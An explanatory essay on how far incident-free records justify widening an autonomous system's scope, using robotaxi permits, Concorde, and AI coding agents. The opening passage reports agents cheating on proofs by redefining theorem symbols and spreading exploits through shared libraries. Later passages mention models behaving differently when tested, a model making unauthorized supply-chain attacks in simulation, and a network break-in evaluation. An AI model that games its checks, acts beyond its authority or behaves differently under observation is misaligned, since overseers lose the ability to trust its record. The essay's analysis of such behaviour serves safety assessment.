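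Something similar has happened without a planted cheater. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to redefine a theorem's symbols so that the theorem became trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* urges caution about how strongly cheating spreads between agents, because in a case where agents shared exploits on a message board, those that found the board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

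### Situations nobody has met yet

Most driving consists of a few common situations, but there is a *long tail* of rare ones, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Each is unlikely on a given day, but there are so many kinds that a large fleet keeps meeting new ones.

The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next event will be of a kind not seen before. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. If a robotaxi company logs 1,000 unusual events over a summer and sorts them into 80 kinds, of which 30 occurred only once, the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about 30/1,000, or 3%. This is because an event picked at random from the log has a 3% chance of being the only one of its kind, and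 such an event would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999.

If none of the 1,000 events led to a crash, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a crash is 0.3% per event. But only 80 of those events were the first of their kind. Based on those 80 alone, the upper bound for an unfamiliar event is 3.7%, and even that may be too low, since the kinds still missing from the log are likely to be rarer and stranger. The estimate also depends on how finely someone sorts the events, because with enough detail every event is unique and the chance of a new kind is 100%.

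*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the long-tail problem to the combination of rare dangerous events and highly varied driving environments. Just 20 yes-or-no features, such as rain, a hidden driveway or a child nearby, can combine in over a million ways. A car may have encountered each feature thousands of times but never the combination it mishandles.

Rarity also makes it hard to build a system that warns of danger. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) finds that existing methods tend to be either too cautious or prone to missing dangerous events. Suppose one moment in 100,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of the dangerous moments but also flags 1% of the safe ones. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Raising its threshold would reduce the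 false alarms but make it miss more of the dangerous moments. Bai and colleagues try to overcome this problem by training in stages, with dangerous events making up more of the data each time.

### How one crash changed Concorde's record

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, entered service in 1976 and had no fatal accident for more than 24 years. On July 25, 2000, one crashed near Paris, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. The fleet had made roughly 80,000 flights by then, so this one crash raised its rate from zero to about 12.5 fatal accidents per million flights, one of the worst of any airliner. Ordinary jets had about one per million or fewer.

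Concorde's crash raised the 95% upper bound on its fatal accident rate only from 37 per million flights to 59. Concorde had made about 80,000 flights, which a typical jet type can make in a few weeks. That was too few for its clean record before the crash to show that it was as safe as other jets. The crash did not prove that it was less safe either, because an airliner with an average of one fatal accident per million flights would have an 8% chance of at least one in 80,000 flights.

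The cause of the Concorde crash was more informative than the number of crashes. A tire burst on a strip of metal on the runway, and a piece of the tire hit the wing and ruptured a fuel tank. No one had died in a Concorde accident before, but tires had burst dozens of times, and several of those bursts had pierced a tank. Every Concorde had the same weakness, and the fleet did not return to passenger service until November 2001, after engineers had lined the tanks and fitted stronger tires.

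### Rate times severity

Expected harm is the rate of incidents multiplied by the average harm each one does. Suppose a coding agent has two faults:

| Fault | Chance per run | Cost per incident | Expected cost per run | Chance that 10,000 runs don't reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupts one customer's entry | 1 in 1,000 | $200 | $0.20 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Deletes the database and its backups | 1 in 1 million | $50 million | $50 | 99% |

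Deleting everything is 1,000 times rarer than corrupting an entry, but its expected cost is 250 times higher. A record of 10,000 clean runs almost rules out the corruption fault, but not the deletion fault. The upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the probability of deletion would allow an expected cost of up to $15,000 per run.

A million clean runs would reduce that limit only to $150. Moving the backups somewhere the agent cannot reach would be much quicker. If that cut the worst loss to $100,000, the expected cost of the fault would drop from $50 to 10 cents per run, even if the agent kept making the mistake at the same rate.

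Shared faults can also make the harm more severe, even when the average number of losses stays the same. A company can help 1,000 customers restore their data if they lose it in different months, but if they all lose it in the same hour, some may wait weeks and the company may not survive.

Even a record that contains incidents can understate their average severity. Suppose 99% of incidents cost $1,000 and the other 1% cost $10 million, for an average of about $101,000. A company that has had 50 incidents has a 60% chance of never having had an expensive one. If it hasn't, its records will show an average cost of $1,000, about 1% of the true average.

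## Whether a clean record carries over to a wider scope or a changed system

The earlier calculations assume that future trials will resemble past ones, but an operator who asks for wider permission usually plans to change something, such as the roads, the software or the amount of human supervision.

### Old and new conditions in one average

Suppose a share w of a system's future operation will take place in conditions it has never met. Its new incident rate will be

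(1 − w) × r + w × u

where r is its rate in the old conditions and u its rate in the new ones. A clean record puts an upper bound on r. It puts no direct bound on u, because none of the exposure took place in the new conditions.

The hypothetical robotaxi fleet drove a million miles on city streets without injuring anyone, so its city rate, r, is at most 3 injury crashes per million miles. If 20% of its future miles are on freeways, city driving will contribute at most 0.8 × 3, or 2.4, to the new overall rate. That overall rate could reach 4.4 if the freeway rate, u, is 10 per million miles, or 12.4 if u is 50. Freeways have no pedestrians or cross traffic, so u might also be lower than r, but the company can't determine this from its city record.

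The company can use the formula to work out how much freeway driving it needs. To show that the overall rate is below 4 injuries per million miles, it has to show that the freeway rate is below 8. By the rule of three, that takes about 375,000 freeway miles without an injury.

The gap is easier to overlook with software. Suppose an agent with read-only access has answered questions from a customer database in 10,000 runs. It has never destroyed data because it couldn't. The company now gives it write access, and 5% of its runs will involve a change. The old rate is exactly zero, so the new rate is 0.05 × u, where u is the fraction of runs involving a change in which the agent destroys data. If u is 1% and the agent does 100,000 runs a month, the company should expect 50 incidents a month. The old record is still indirect evidence, since an agent that often read the wrong table would probably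 also write to the wrong table.

A record can also become weaker evidence when familiar conditions become more common. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, write a system's failure rate as a sum over types of demand, multiplying each type's share of all demands by the chance of failing on it. Suppose rainy nights made up 1% of the fleet's summer miles and will make up 10% of its winter miles. The summer record is consistent with 3 injury crashes per million miles overall, and all of them could come from rainy nights, at a rate of 300 per million rainy-night miles. If that rate stayed the same in winter, rainy nights would produce 30 injury crashes per million miles driven overall.

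In general, if the danger of each type of condition stays the same, the upper bound rises by the largest factor by which any type's share grows. Here that factor is ten. If a condition was absent from the record, the factor is infinite and there is no bound. The company with the hypothetical coding agent could apply this rule to its own logs. If changes to table structure made up 2% of past runs and will make up 10% of future ones, the bound of 0.3% rises to 1.5%.

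Under the standard IEC 61508, past use counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues think this is arguably too strict. A small change can drastically reduce reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though somewhat less so, and it is hard to decide how much less.

### Two cities and two versions

Conservative Bayesian inference offers one way to decide. Zhao and colleagues extend it to a car that has driven in city A without a death and is about to start in city B. Their assessor is again 90% confident, before any driving, that the car's death rate in A is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The assessor also states a confidence φ that B is no more dangerous for the car than A. They ask how many death-free miles the car needs in B before the assessor can be 95% confident that it is as safe there as human drivers.

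The most pessimistic prior that fits these beliefs has only three possibilities. With φ at 99%, they are:

| Death rate in A | Death rate in B | Prior probability | Chance of 69 million clean miles in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| On target | On target | 89% | 99% |
| Just above the human rate | Just above the human rate | 10% | 47% |
| Almost zero | Just above the human rate | 1% | Almost 100% |

The car is safe enough in B only in the first row. After 69 million clean miles in A, multiplying the last two columns gives the three rows weights of about 0.883, 0.047 and 0.010, so the confidence that the car is safe enough in B is 0.883 out of 0.940, or 94%. The clean miles halved the weight of the second row but did not change the third, because a car that is nearly perfect in A would have a clean record there anyway, so only driving in B can reduce the third row's weight.

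The table below shows how much driving in B it takes to reach 95%. The middle column gives the result of Zhao and colleagues' formula for a car with no record in A.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Clean miles needed in B with no record in A | Clean miles needed in B after 69 million in A |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | 0 |
| 99% | 79 million | About 19 million |
| 80% | 194 million | About 170 million |

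A record from A can count for much less in B if the assessor thinks B is probably no worse but isn't certain. With certainty, miles in A count fully as miles in B. At 99% confidence, the 69 million miles in A reduce the miles needed in B by 60 million, but at 80% confidence they reduce them by only about 20 million.

Zhao and colleagues explain that B needs 170 million miles, compared with 69 million for A, because the assessor had strong direct confidence in the car's safety in A but has only the weaker belief that it is probably no less safe in B. An assessor with separate grounds for 90% confidence in B could use those instead. Zhao and colleagues advise against simply discarding what is known about A, although comparing the answers with and without it can be informative.

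The same mathematics covers a software update, with the old version as A and the new one as B.

### When a longer record in A hurts B

As the current version's clean record grows, confidence in its replacement can rise and then fall. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the current version of an agent destroys data in at most 1 of 10,000 runs, and 95% confident that its replacement is no worse. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, confidence that the replacement destroys data in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs is 85% before either version has run. It rises to 92% after about 2,900 clean runs of the current version, then falls to 70% after 20,000.

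A version that only just met the target of 1 failure in 10,000 runs would have a 14% chance of completing 20,000 clean runs, while a nearly perfect version would almost certainly do so. The long record is evidence that the old version is exceptionally good, which makes it harder for a replacement to match. The assessor left a 5% chance that the replacement is worse, but did not say how that chance depends on how good the old version is. The method therefore assumes the worst case, in which the replacement is worse precisely when the old version is nearly perfect.

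Something like this can happen in practice. A car may have a perfect record in one city because its developers tuned it to that city's junctions, and the same tuning could make it worse elsewhere. But the size of the fall in confidence comes from the worst-case assumption. Salako and colleagues show that a clean record no longer reduces that 95% confidence if the assessor can argue that the replacement's chance of being an improvement doesn't depend on how good the old version is. In the example, confidence in the replacement would then stay at about 95% or higher after 20,000 runs.

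In one of Salako and colleagues' examples for cars, also with 95% confidence that B is no worse, the turning point comes only after about 529 million death-free miles in A, nearly twice the total that Waymo had driven by June 2026. Salako and Muhammad mention later research in which the assessor also has some prior confidence that the software has no faults. Earlier operation can then strengthen the case for a changed system even with little data from after the change.

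### Where the confidence that B is no worse comes from

An operator needs evidence for φ. Salako and colleagues give several possible grounds, including removing known defects, adding an independent safety monitor, and moving to conditions with fewer of the situations that usually cause trouble. None of these justifies certainty. Bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs, for instance, so Salako and colleagues would base φ on how often similar fixes have made similar systems less reliable. If 3 of a company's last 60 fixes reduced reliability, φ would be about 95%.

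They also found that similar-sounding statements of this belief can lead to quite different conclusions. They call choosing whichever statement gives the best result "an unethical and dangerous practice".

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give an example in which a driverless car stays in the same city with the same software but moves from autumn and winter to spring and summer. An assessor wants to support the claim that the car's failure rate in the warmer months is below 1 in 1,000. Adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of driving in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that the warmer months are no worse. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 of 10,000 scenarios.

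With 200 clean scenarios from the warmer months and none from the colder ones, confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the colder months raises it to 89.9%, after which it levels off. By this calculation, those 1,000 scenarios can replace about 120 from the warmer months, which are the new conditions.

This is a numerical illustration, not the result of road tests. The exchange rate depends on the chosen inputs, especially the 90%. The fall from 14% to 9% makes the 90% plausible, but the 90% is not derived from it. If an assessor knew that each type of scenario was equally dangerous in both seasons, the rule about growing shares would apply, and the old record would carry over almost in full. The share of ordinary scenarios grows only from 86% to 91%, so the upper bound would rise by less than 6%. Most of the lost value therefore comes from doubt about whether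 the seasons are comparable.

The example also covers the easier case, in which adverse scenarios become a smaller share of driving. The hypothetical fleet has driven from April to September and is heading into winter, so its operator could not claim that conditions will be no worse. If the shares were reversed, adverse scenarios would grow from 9% to 14% of driving and the fleet's upper bound would rise by 56%, even if winter driving involved nothing new to the fleet.

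### New conditions

Waymo's expansion provides some field evidence on how results vary between places. The 2026 study by IIHS covered Phoenix, where Waymo opened its service to the public in 2020, and three cities it added later: San Francisco (2022), Los Angeles (2023) and, on a small scale, Austin (2024). The overall reduction of 68% in police-reportable crashes per mile concealed wide differences between them:

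| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher (small sample) |

Based on the Phoenix result, the cars would have been expected to have 24 crashes in San Francisco for every 100 that human drivers have. The study found 65, or 2.7 times as many. The cars still did better than human drivers in San Francisco, but by less than in Phoenix.

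Chance probably does not explain the whole gap, even though the study counted only 64 driverless crashes. If each of these two cities had about 20 of them, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. Record-keeping may explain part of it, since Streetsblog's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) cautions that San Francisco's figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. Each city's figure is also relative to its own human drivers, so a smaller reduction does not necessarily mean that Waymo's cars crash more often per mile there.

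Austin's result is almost uninformative. Over the whole study, Waymo had 1.3 police-reportable crashes per million miles, and human drivers would have had about 4. Suppose Waymo had driven 500,000 miles in Austin and had two crashes. Human drivers would also have had about two over that distance, so Waymo would appear to offer no improvement. But cars that crash at Waymo's average rate would still have a 14% chance of at least two crashes in 500,000 miles. Based on two crashes alone, Waymo's true rate in Austin could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to more than three times it.

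The Austin figure therefore does not show whether Waymo's safety carried over. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 10.7 million driverless miles in Austin by the end of 2025, out of 170.7 million in total. That is enough to draw some conclusions about common crashes there, but a regulator deciding in 2024 would have had to rely on data from the other three cities.

The fleet's overall result is an average over cities, so it can change without any change in the cars. A fleet that matched Waymo's results in Phoenix and San Francisco, with its miles split evenly between them, would have 56% fewer crashes than human drivers. If three-quarters of its miles were in San Francisco, the reduction would be 45%. Both figures assume, for simplicity, that human drivers crash equally often in the two cities.

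### New software or a new model

Operators often keep adding to the same count of clean runs after they update a system. Suppose the coding agent's 1,000 clean runs came from four versions of its model, with 400, 300, 250 and 50 runs. The company can claim an upper bound of 0.3% on the incident rate only if it treats all four versions as the same agent. The current version has only 50 clean runs, which give a bound of about 6%.

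Zhao and colleagues argue that a falling failure rate is not a good reason to trust the latest version of a system, even though companies usually update systems to improve them. They had earlier fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's *disengagements*, in which a human driver takes over from the automated system. Such models can predict future disengagements well enough to help plan road tests. But a downward trend doesn't mean that every update is an improvement, and a model that extrapolates the trend can't reveal a bad update until the next failure occurs.

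Suppose each update has a 90% chance of halving the incident rate and a 10% chance of multiplying it by 20. The average rate after the next update is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.45 times the current one. An operator has a 59% chance of seeing five good updates in a row, and might then reasonably but wrongly expect the sixth to lower the rate on average.

A model's failure in every test run can reveal little about what its successor can do. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which OpenAI's models tried to break into a simulated company network. The network had stronger security controls than the institute's earlier test, The Last Ones, and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 runs that finished,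 and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute's chief executive had expected the test to remain unsolved for much longer.

If Sol also had 12 attempts, the 95% upper bound on its chance of success was 22%. The same calculation applied to GPT-6.2 Astra's successes gives a lower bound of 78%. Both bounds can be correct because they describe different models. A company that had kept Sol inside a similar network, relying on Sol's failure to break through such defenses, would have lost that protection when it upgraded to Astra.

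The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and no security team was defending the network, so the test did not measure how dangerous these models are in ordinary use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more internal access than intended, and that Sol, which scored zero, might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompting.

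Other tests had already shown that Sol was far from harmless. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 14% to 17% for Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 30% to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. In a separate set of simulated attacks, the average success rate was 27% for Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, but that result calls for the same caution.

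When an attack requires many steps in sequence, a moderate improvement on each step can take a model from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding. If a break-in takes 20 steps and a model completes each with 80% probability, it succeeds about 1% of the time and would probably fail 12 attempts in a row. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. This may not be exactly what happened in the institute's network, but it is a reason to track partial progress as well as complete successes.

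A successor can also be more prone to harmful actions. The AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software or services that others depend on) in a simulation more often than previous OpenAI models did. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, in which case a clean test record would not carry over to real use, even for the same model.

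### Removing the human supervisor

The coding agent's company plans to keep the same tasks and model but remove the engineer, which changes the system that produced the record.

Suppose the agent would destroy data in a share h of its runs if nobody intervened, and the engineer catches a share c of those cases. The incident rate with the engineer present is h × (1 − c), and the clean record limits only this product. After n clean runs, the bound on h is therefore

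3/(n(1 − c))

A clean record is weaker evidence about how a system would behave unsupervised when its supervisor catches more errors. If the engineer catches 90% of destructive commands, the agent's 1,000 clean runs give an upper bound of 3% for the agent alone, instead of 0.3%. If the engineer catches 99%, the bound is 30%.

The claim that the new arrangement is probably no worse than the old one would be hard to justify here. Salako and colleagues explain that adding an independent safety monitor usually means the new system fails only where the old one would have. Unless the engineer sometimes caused failures, removing the engineer can only raise the incident rate or leave it unchanged, so φ, the probability that the new arrangement is no worse, is the probability that the engineer made no difference. In Zhao and colleagues' two-version model, an assessor with 90% confidence in the old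 arrangement gets no support for the new one if φ is 10% or less.

To learn more from the 40 runs in which the engineer refused or changed a command, the company could execute the original commands on a copy of the database. If none of them destroys data, the agent's own record looks clean and the bound of 0.3% becomes more credible. If two do, the estimate for the agent alone is 2 in 1,000, with a 95% upper bound of 6.3 in 1,000. This test is imperfect because nobody knows what the agent would have done next if the engineer had let the original command through.

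A count of interventions is much less useful if nobody examines them. Zhao and colleagues point out that safety drivers sometimes take over because the ride is uncomfortable or because they don't trust the car in an unfamiliar situation. At other times, neither the driver nor the car notices a danger, and luck prevents a crash. A company that wants to report fewer disengagements also has an incentive to lower the count without making the car safer.

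Supervisors also change as a system improves. They are likely to trust it more and pay less attention, which makes them less able to step in when needed. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake on 4% of its trips, and its safety driver catches 99% of them. After an update, the car makes such mistakes on 2% of trips, but the driver has relaxed and catches only 90%. Interventions fall from about 4% of trips to 1.8%, but uncaught mistakes rise from 4 to 20 per 10,000 trips.

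In that example, the car and its driver together would be more dangerous than before, even though the car makes half as many mistakes and its developers and anyone reading the intervention log would see progress. Removing the driver would increase the danger further, leaving 200 uncaught mistakes per 10,000 trips.

Reports that combine supervised and unsupervised operation make the problem harder to see. Of the 89 police-reportable Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 25 happened under human supervision. Dividing all 89 by the driverless miles would have overstated the driverless crash rate by 39%, while adding supervised miles without their crashes would have understated it. The researchers could separate the two kinds of operation because Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.

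Besides correcting mistakes, a supervisor keeps the system out of risky situations. A safety driver who sees a flooded road can turn back, and an engineer can decline to give the agent a task that looks too risky. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that operation without a human driver greatly widens the range of safety concerns, and that the vehicle then has to enforce its own operating limits. If the vehicle doesn't recognize when it has left the conditions it was designed for, removing the driver also raises w, the share of operation in conditions its record does not cover.

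## How robotaxi and driverless-truck operators expand on their driving records

In California, a robotaxi company needs separate permission to remove the human driver, to open the service to the public, and to add a new area or type of road. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants these permissions. Under rules it finalized in 2026, companies must log a minimum number of test miles before most of these steps. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may charge passengers.

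### The minimum miles and what they could show

A company first tests its cars with a driver in the seat, then without one, and only then deploys them, meaning it runs them outside a testing program. The minimum mileages come from two California DMV regulations, the *Order to Adopt* for testing and the *Order to Adopt* for deployment. The table adds the 95% upper bound on the incident rate that the rule of three would give if a company had no incidents in those miles.

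| Step | Cars: test miles | Cars: bound per million miles | Heavy trucks: test miles | Heavy trucks: bound per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test without a driver | 50,000 with a driver | 60 | 500,000 with a driver | 6 |
| Deploy without a driver | 50,000 more without a driver | 60 | 500,000 more without a driver | 6 |
| Widen either permit later | 25,000 | 120 | 250,000 | 12 |

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Cars with that crash rate would have an 83% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and cars with ten times that rate would have a 15% chance. Over 25,000 miles, the chance for the more dangerous cars rises to 39%. Driving 50,000 miles without a death gives an upper bound on the death rate that is more than 5,000 times the human rate RAND used.

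California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the department based the 50,000-mile minimum on data from companies that had already won approval for driverless testing. The department did not derive the minimums from a target incident rate. It regards the miles as enough experience to apply, and promises not to rely on them alone. The miles do not have to be free of incidents, so a company that had three crashes during those miles can still apply, as long as it reports them.

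A large company can easily meet the entry requirement of 50,000 miles. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counted more than 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025, or about 50,000 miles every two days across all companies.

The 25,000-mile requirement for widening a permit is harder to defend. A company has to drive those miles "throughout" the intended operational design domain, but the DMV sets no minimum for the new part. If the hypothetical robotaxi fleet wants to add freeways and does a fifth of its test driving there, it will have 5,000 freeway miles. Even with no injury crashes in those miles, the upper bound would be 600 injury crashes per million freeway miles.

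Truck companies may drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles in other states if they file the same reports for those miles. The remaining 100,000 miles in California would give a bound of 30 per million miles.

A company with a deployment permit needs an amended one before it adds a type of road, an area, a vehicle model or hours of operation, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The DMV's list of changes that require an amendment does not include new software or more cars of an approved model, so a company could replace the software it used when it got the permit, or deploy ten times as many of those cars, without submitting a new application.

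### What the DMV examines besides mileage

An applicant for a first driverless deployment permit submits its mileage, its federal collision reports from the past year, and records of hard braking and of cars that got stuck. It also describes its *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case must cover cybersecurity and risks specific to machine learning, among other things. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* calls for an explanation of how the evidence supports the case, rather than all the evidence, which may be highly technical and voluminous.

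The company certifies that it is satisfied its vehicles are safe, and the DMV approves the application if it is satisfied that they pose no "unreasonable risk". The regulations do not define that phrase, as the law blog Inside Global Tech notes. The DMV can therefore consider much more than a period without observed incidents, but an outsider can't tell how much that period influenced its decision.

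The department also stopped collecting reports of every disengagement. It found that they gave no meaningful safety insights because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies now report only takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation of the driving system. This excludes many uninformative reports, but it may also exclude some warnings. For example, a company might not count a takeover in which a test driver grabs the wheel because the car is heading into a coned-off lane, if every component is working as designed.

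The Silicon Valley Leadership Group (SVLG), an industry group, objected that nobody had established a baseline from human-driven trucks for figures such as hard braking. That is a fair objection to judging a company by one year's count, but the counts could still show whether its trucks brake hard more often after a route change.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began driverless freeway trips in Phoenix in January 2024 with its employees as passengers. By March 2025, its California permit covered freeways, every speed limit and all weather except widespread snow or ice. In November 2025 it became the first American company to offer the public driverless freeway rides, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*.

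Later that month, the DMV expanded the area in which Waymo could operate to include Sacramento and San Diego. Waymo had previously been limited to the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, around Los Angeles, mainly the city itself, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. In January 2026, Waymo asked the CPUC to approve an updated passenger safety plan so that it could carry paying passengers in the new area.

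On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. The company paused its freeway service in several cities, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars over the problem. It still planned to be in more than 20 cities by the end of the year, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported on July 29 that the freeway rides were coming back. On August 14, the CPUC approved Waymo's safety plan in a decision about new areas and a new vehicle rather than freeways specifically (CPUC, 2026).

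In early November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying that the latest incidents happened despite the restrictions and fixes that followed the May 18 incidents.

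The order covers driverless testing as well as public service, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Service on ordinary streets continued.

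Waymo replied, in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), that safety is at the foundation of everything it does and that no injuries or collisions had resulted. Nobody disputes that there were no injuries or collisions, but this is very weak evidence that such incidents are harmless. Four cars did something dangerous in November and none of them hit anyone. If those were four independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision in each would be 53%. The three cars near Burlingame entered the same closure, so it may be fairer to count two trials, which raises the bound to 78%.

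Waymo counted collisions and injuries, while the DMV counted cars entering places where people work on foot behind cones. The DMV's measure is a leading indicator, which let the regulator learn about the problem without waiting for a worker to be injured. The drawback of acting early is that the ban may put some passengers back in cars with human drivers. Nobody can say which effect is larger without a freeway crash rate for Waymo.

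Before its driverless cars can return to California freeways, Waymo has to give the DMV sufficient evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Several months without an incident under the ban would not provide that evidence, because the cars would not be driving on those freeways without a human on board. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that testing with human specialists on board will continue. Waymo could also set up closures on a test track. If its cars stayed out of 299 varied closures in a row, Waymo could say with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than 1% of such closures.

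### Whether Waymo relied on a quiet period

Waymo's filings suggest that it relied on more than the absence of incidents. In its January filing, *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo writes that it has found its technology "highly transferable to new environments", but that it still completes a thorough validation process before driving without a human in any new area, and then keeps monitoring for problems. Since 2020 it has also published accounts of how it combines hazard analysis, simulation, closed-course tests and supervised driving on public roads to decide whether a software release is ready.

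The letter cites the driving record as support, but it refers to Waymo's published comparison with human drivers, not to a count of zero incidents. The letter describes that comparison as covering surface streets, so it was relevant to opening in San Diego, where most driving would be on such streets, and much less relevant to freeways.

Waymo has not published enough to show why its validation didn't prevent the incursions, but their rarity alone could explain it. Suppose a car meets an active freeway closure once every 10,000 miles and wrongly enters one closure in 100. In a million miles of freeway testing, the fleet would meet about 100 closures and have a 37% chance of entering none of them. Over 10 million miles of service, the company should expect ten incursions.

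This can't be the whole explanation for November, because by then Waymo knew about the problem and had recalled the cars to fix it. It needed evidence about the fix, and its good record on everything else was irrelevant. Nothing in the public record shows that Waymo went back to the freeway because a few weeks had passed without trouble, though a critic could infer it.

### Cruise in San Francisco

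Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, argued more directly from the absence of serious harm. In the summer of 2023, it wanted to offer paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. Until then, it could charge for them only at night and in part of the city. It had driven about 3 million driverless miles and told reporters that its cars had gone millions of miles without a death or life-threatening injury. It also published an analysis of its first million driverless miles, which found 54% fewer collisions than human drivers had in a comparable setting.

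Three million miles without a death or life-threatening injury give an upper bound of one per million miles. By Waymo's later benchmark, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with a death or serious injury per million miles. At that rate, Cruise would have had a 53% chance of a clean record, so its claim of zero could not show that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers.

The record was also clean only by some definitions. San Francisco's fire department had logged dozens of cases in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, and city officials opposed the expansion. The CPUC approved it for both Cruise and Waymo on August 10, 2023, by a vote of three to one. John Reynolds, a commissioner who voted in favor, acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers and spoke of the technology's potential. Cruise plainly used its clean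 record to argue for the expansion, but it is less clear that the record persuaded the commission.

A week later, a Cruise car with a passenger inside collided with a fire truck, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. Its software then misjudged the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

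Cruise staff met the DMV the next day and did not mention the dragging. They relied on a video to show it, but outside lawyers the company later hired found that a bad internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing an unreasonable risk to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operation everywhere two days later and never resumed driverless public service. General Motors stopped funding Cruise in December 2024.

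When Cruise recalled its 950 cars that November, it estimated that without new software a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there was a 74% to 97% chance that no such crash would happen in the 3 million miles before the approval.

The crash was also weak evidence about Cruise's overall rate of serious harm. The cars had driven about 5 million miles by then, and human drivers would have been in about one serious crash over that distance by Waymo's benchmark. If the DMV had looked only at the rate, it would have had no strong reason to suspend the permits. But every car had the same fault, and the company had left out the worst part when it reported its worst crash. After that omission, the DMV had no reason to trust the company's reports that no incidents had occurred.

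### Aurora's trucks

Aurora, a self-driving truck company, began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. At launch, its trucks had driven about 1,200 miles without a driver, too few to be much evidence of safety by themselves. Aurora based its decision to launch on a safety case it had completed the month before and on about 3 million miles its trucks had driven autonomously under human supervision.

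By October 2025 the company had reported 100,000 driverless miles with no collision attributed to its system, and it opened a second route, from Fort Worth to El Paso. By January 2026 it had reported 250,000 miles, again with no attributed collision, and it added more routes in the following weeks. Those records give upper bounds of 30 and 12 attributed collisions per million miles, respectively.

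By federal counts, American trucks of this size are in roughly 0.3 to 0.4 injury crashes per million miles, so an ordinary human-driven truck would have at least a 90% chance of driving 250,000 miles without one. In California, Aurora would have needed 500,000 driverless test miles before it could apply to deploy. Texas had no such minimum, and CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that California had lost considerable ground to states like Texas and Arizona.

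The word "attributed" narrows the claim considerably. If a driverless truck brakes hard for a plastic bag and the car behind runs into it, an investigator would probably blame the car for following too closely. The collision would then not count against the truck, even if a human trucker would have driven over the bag. Reporting every collision, along with the company's view of who was at fault, would avoid the problem.

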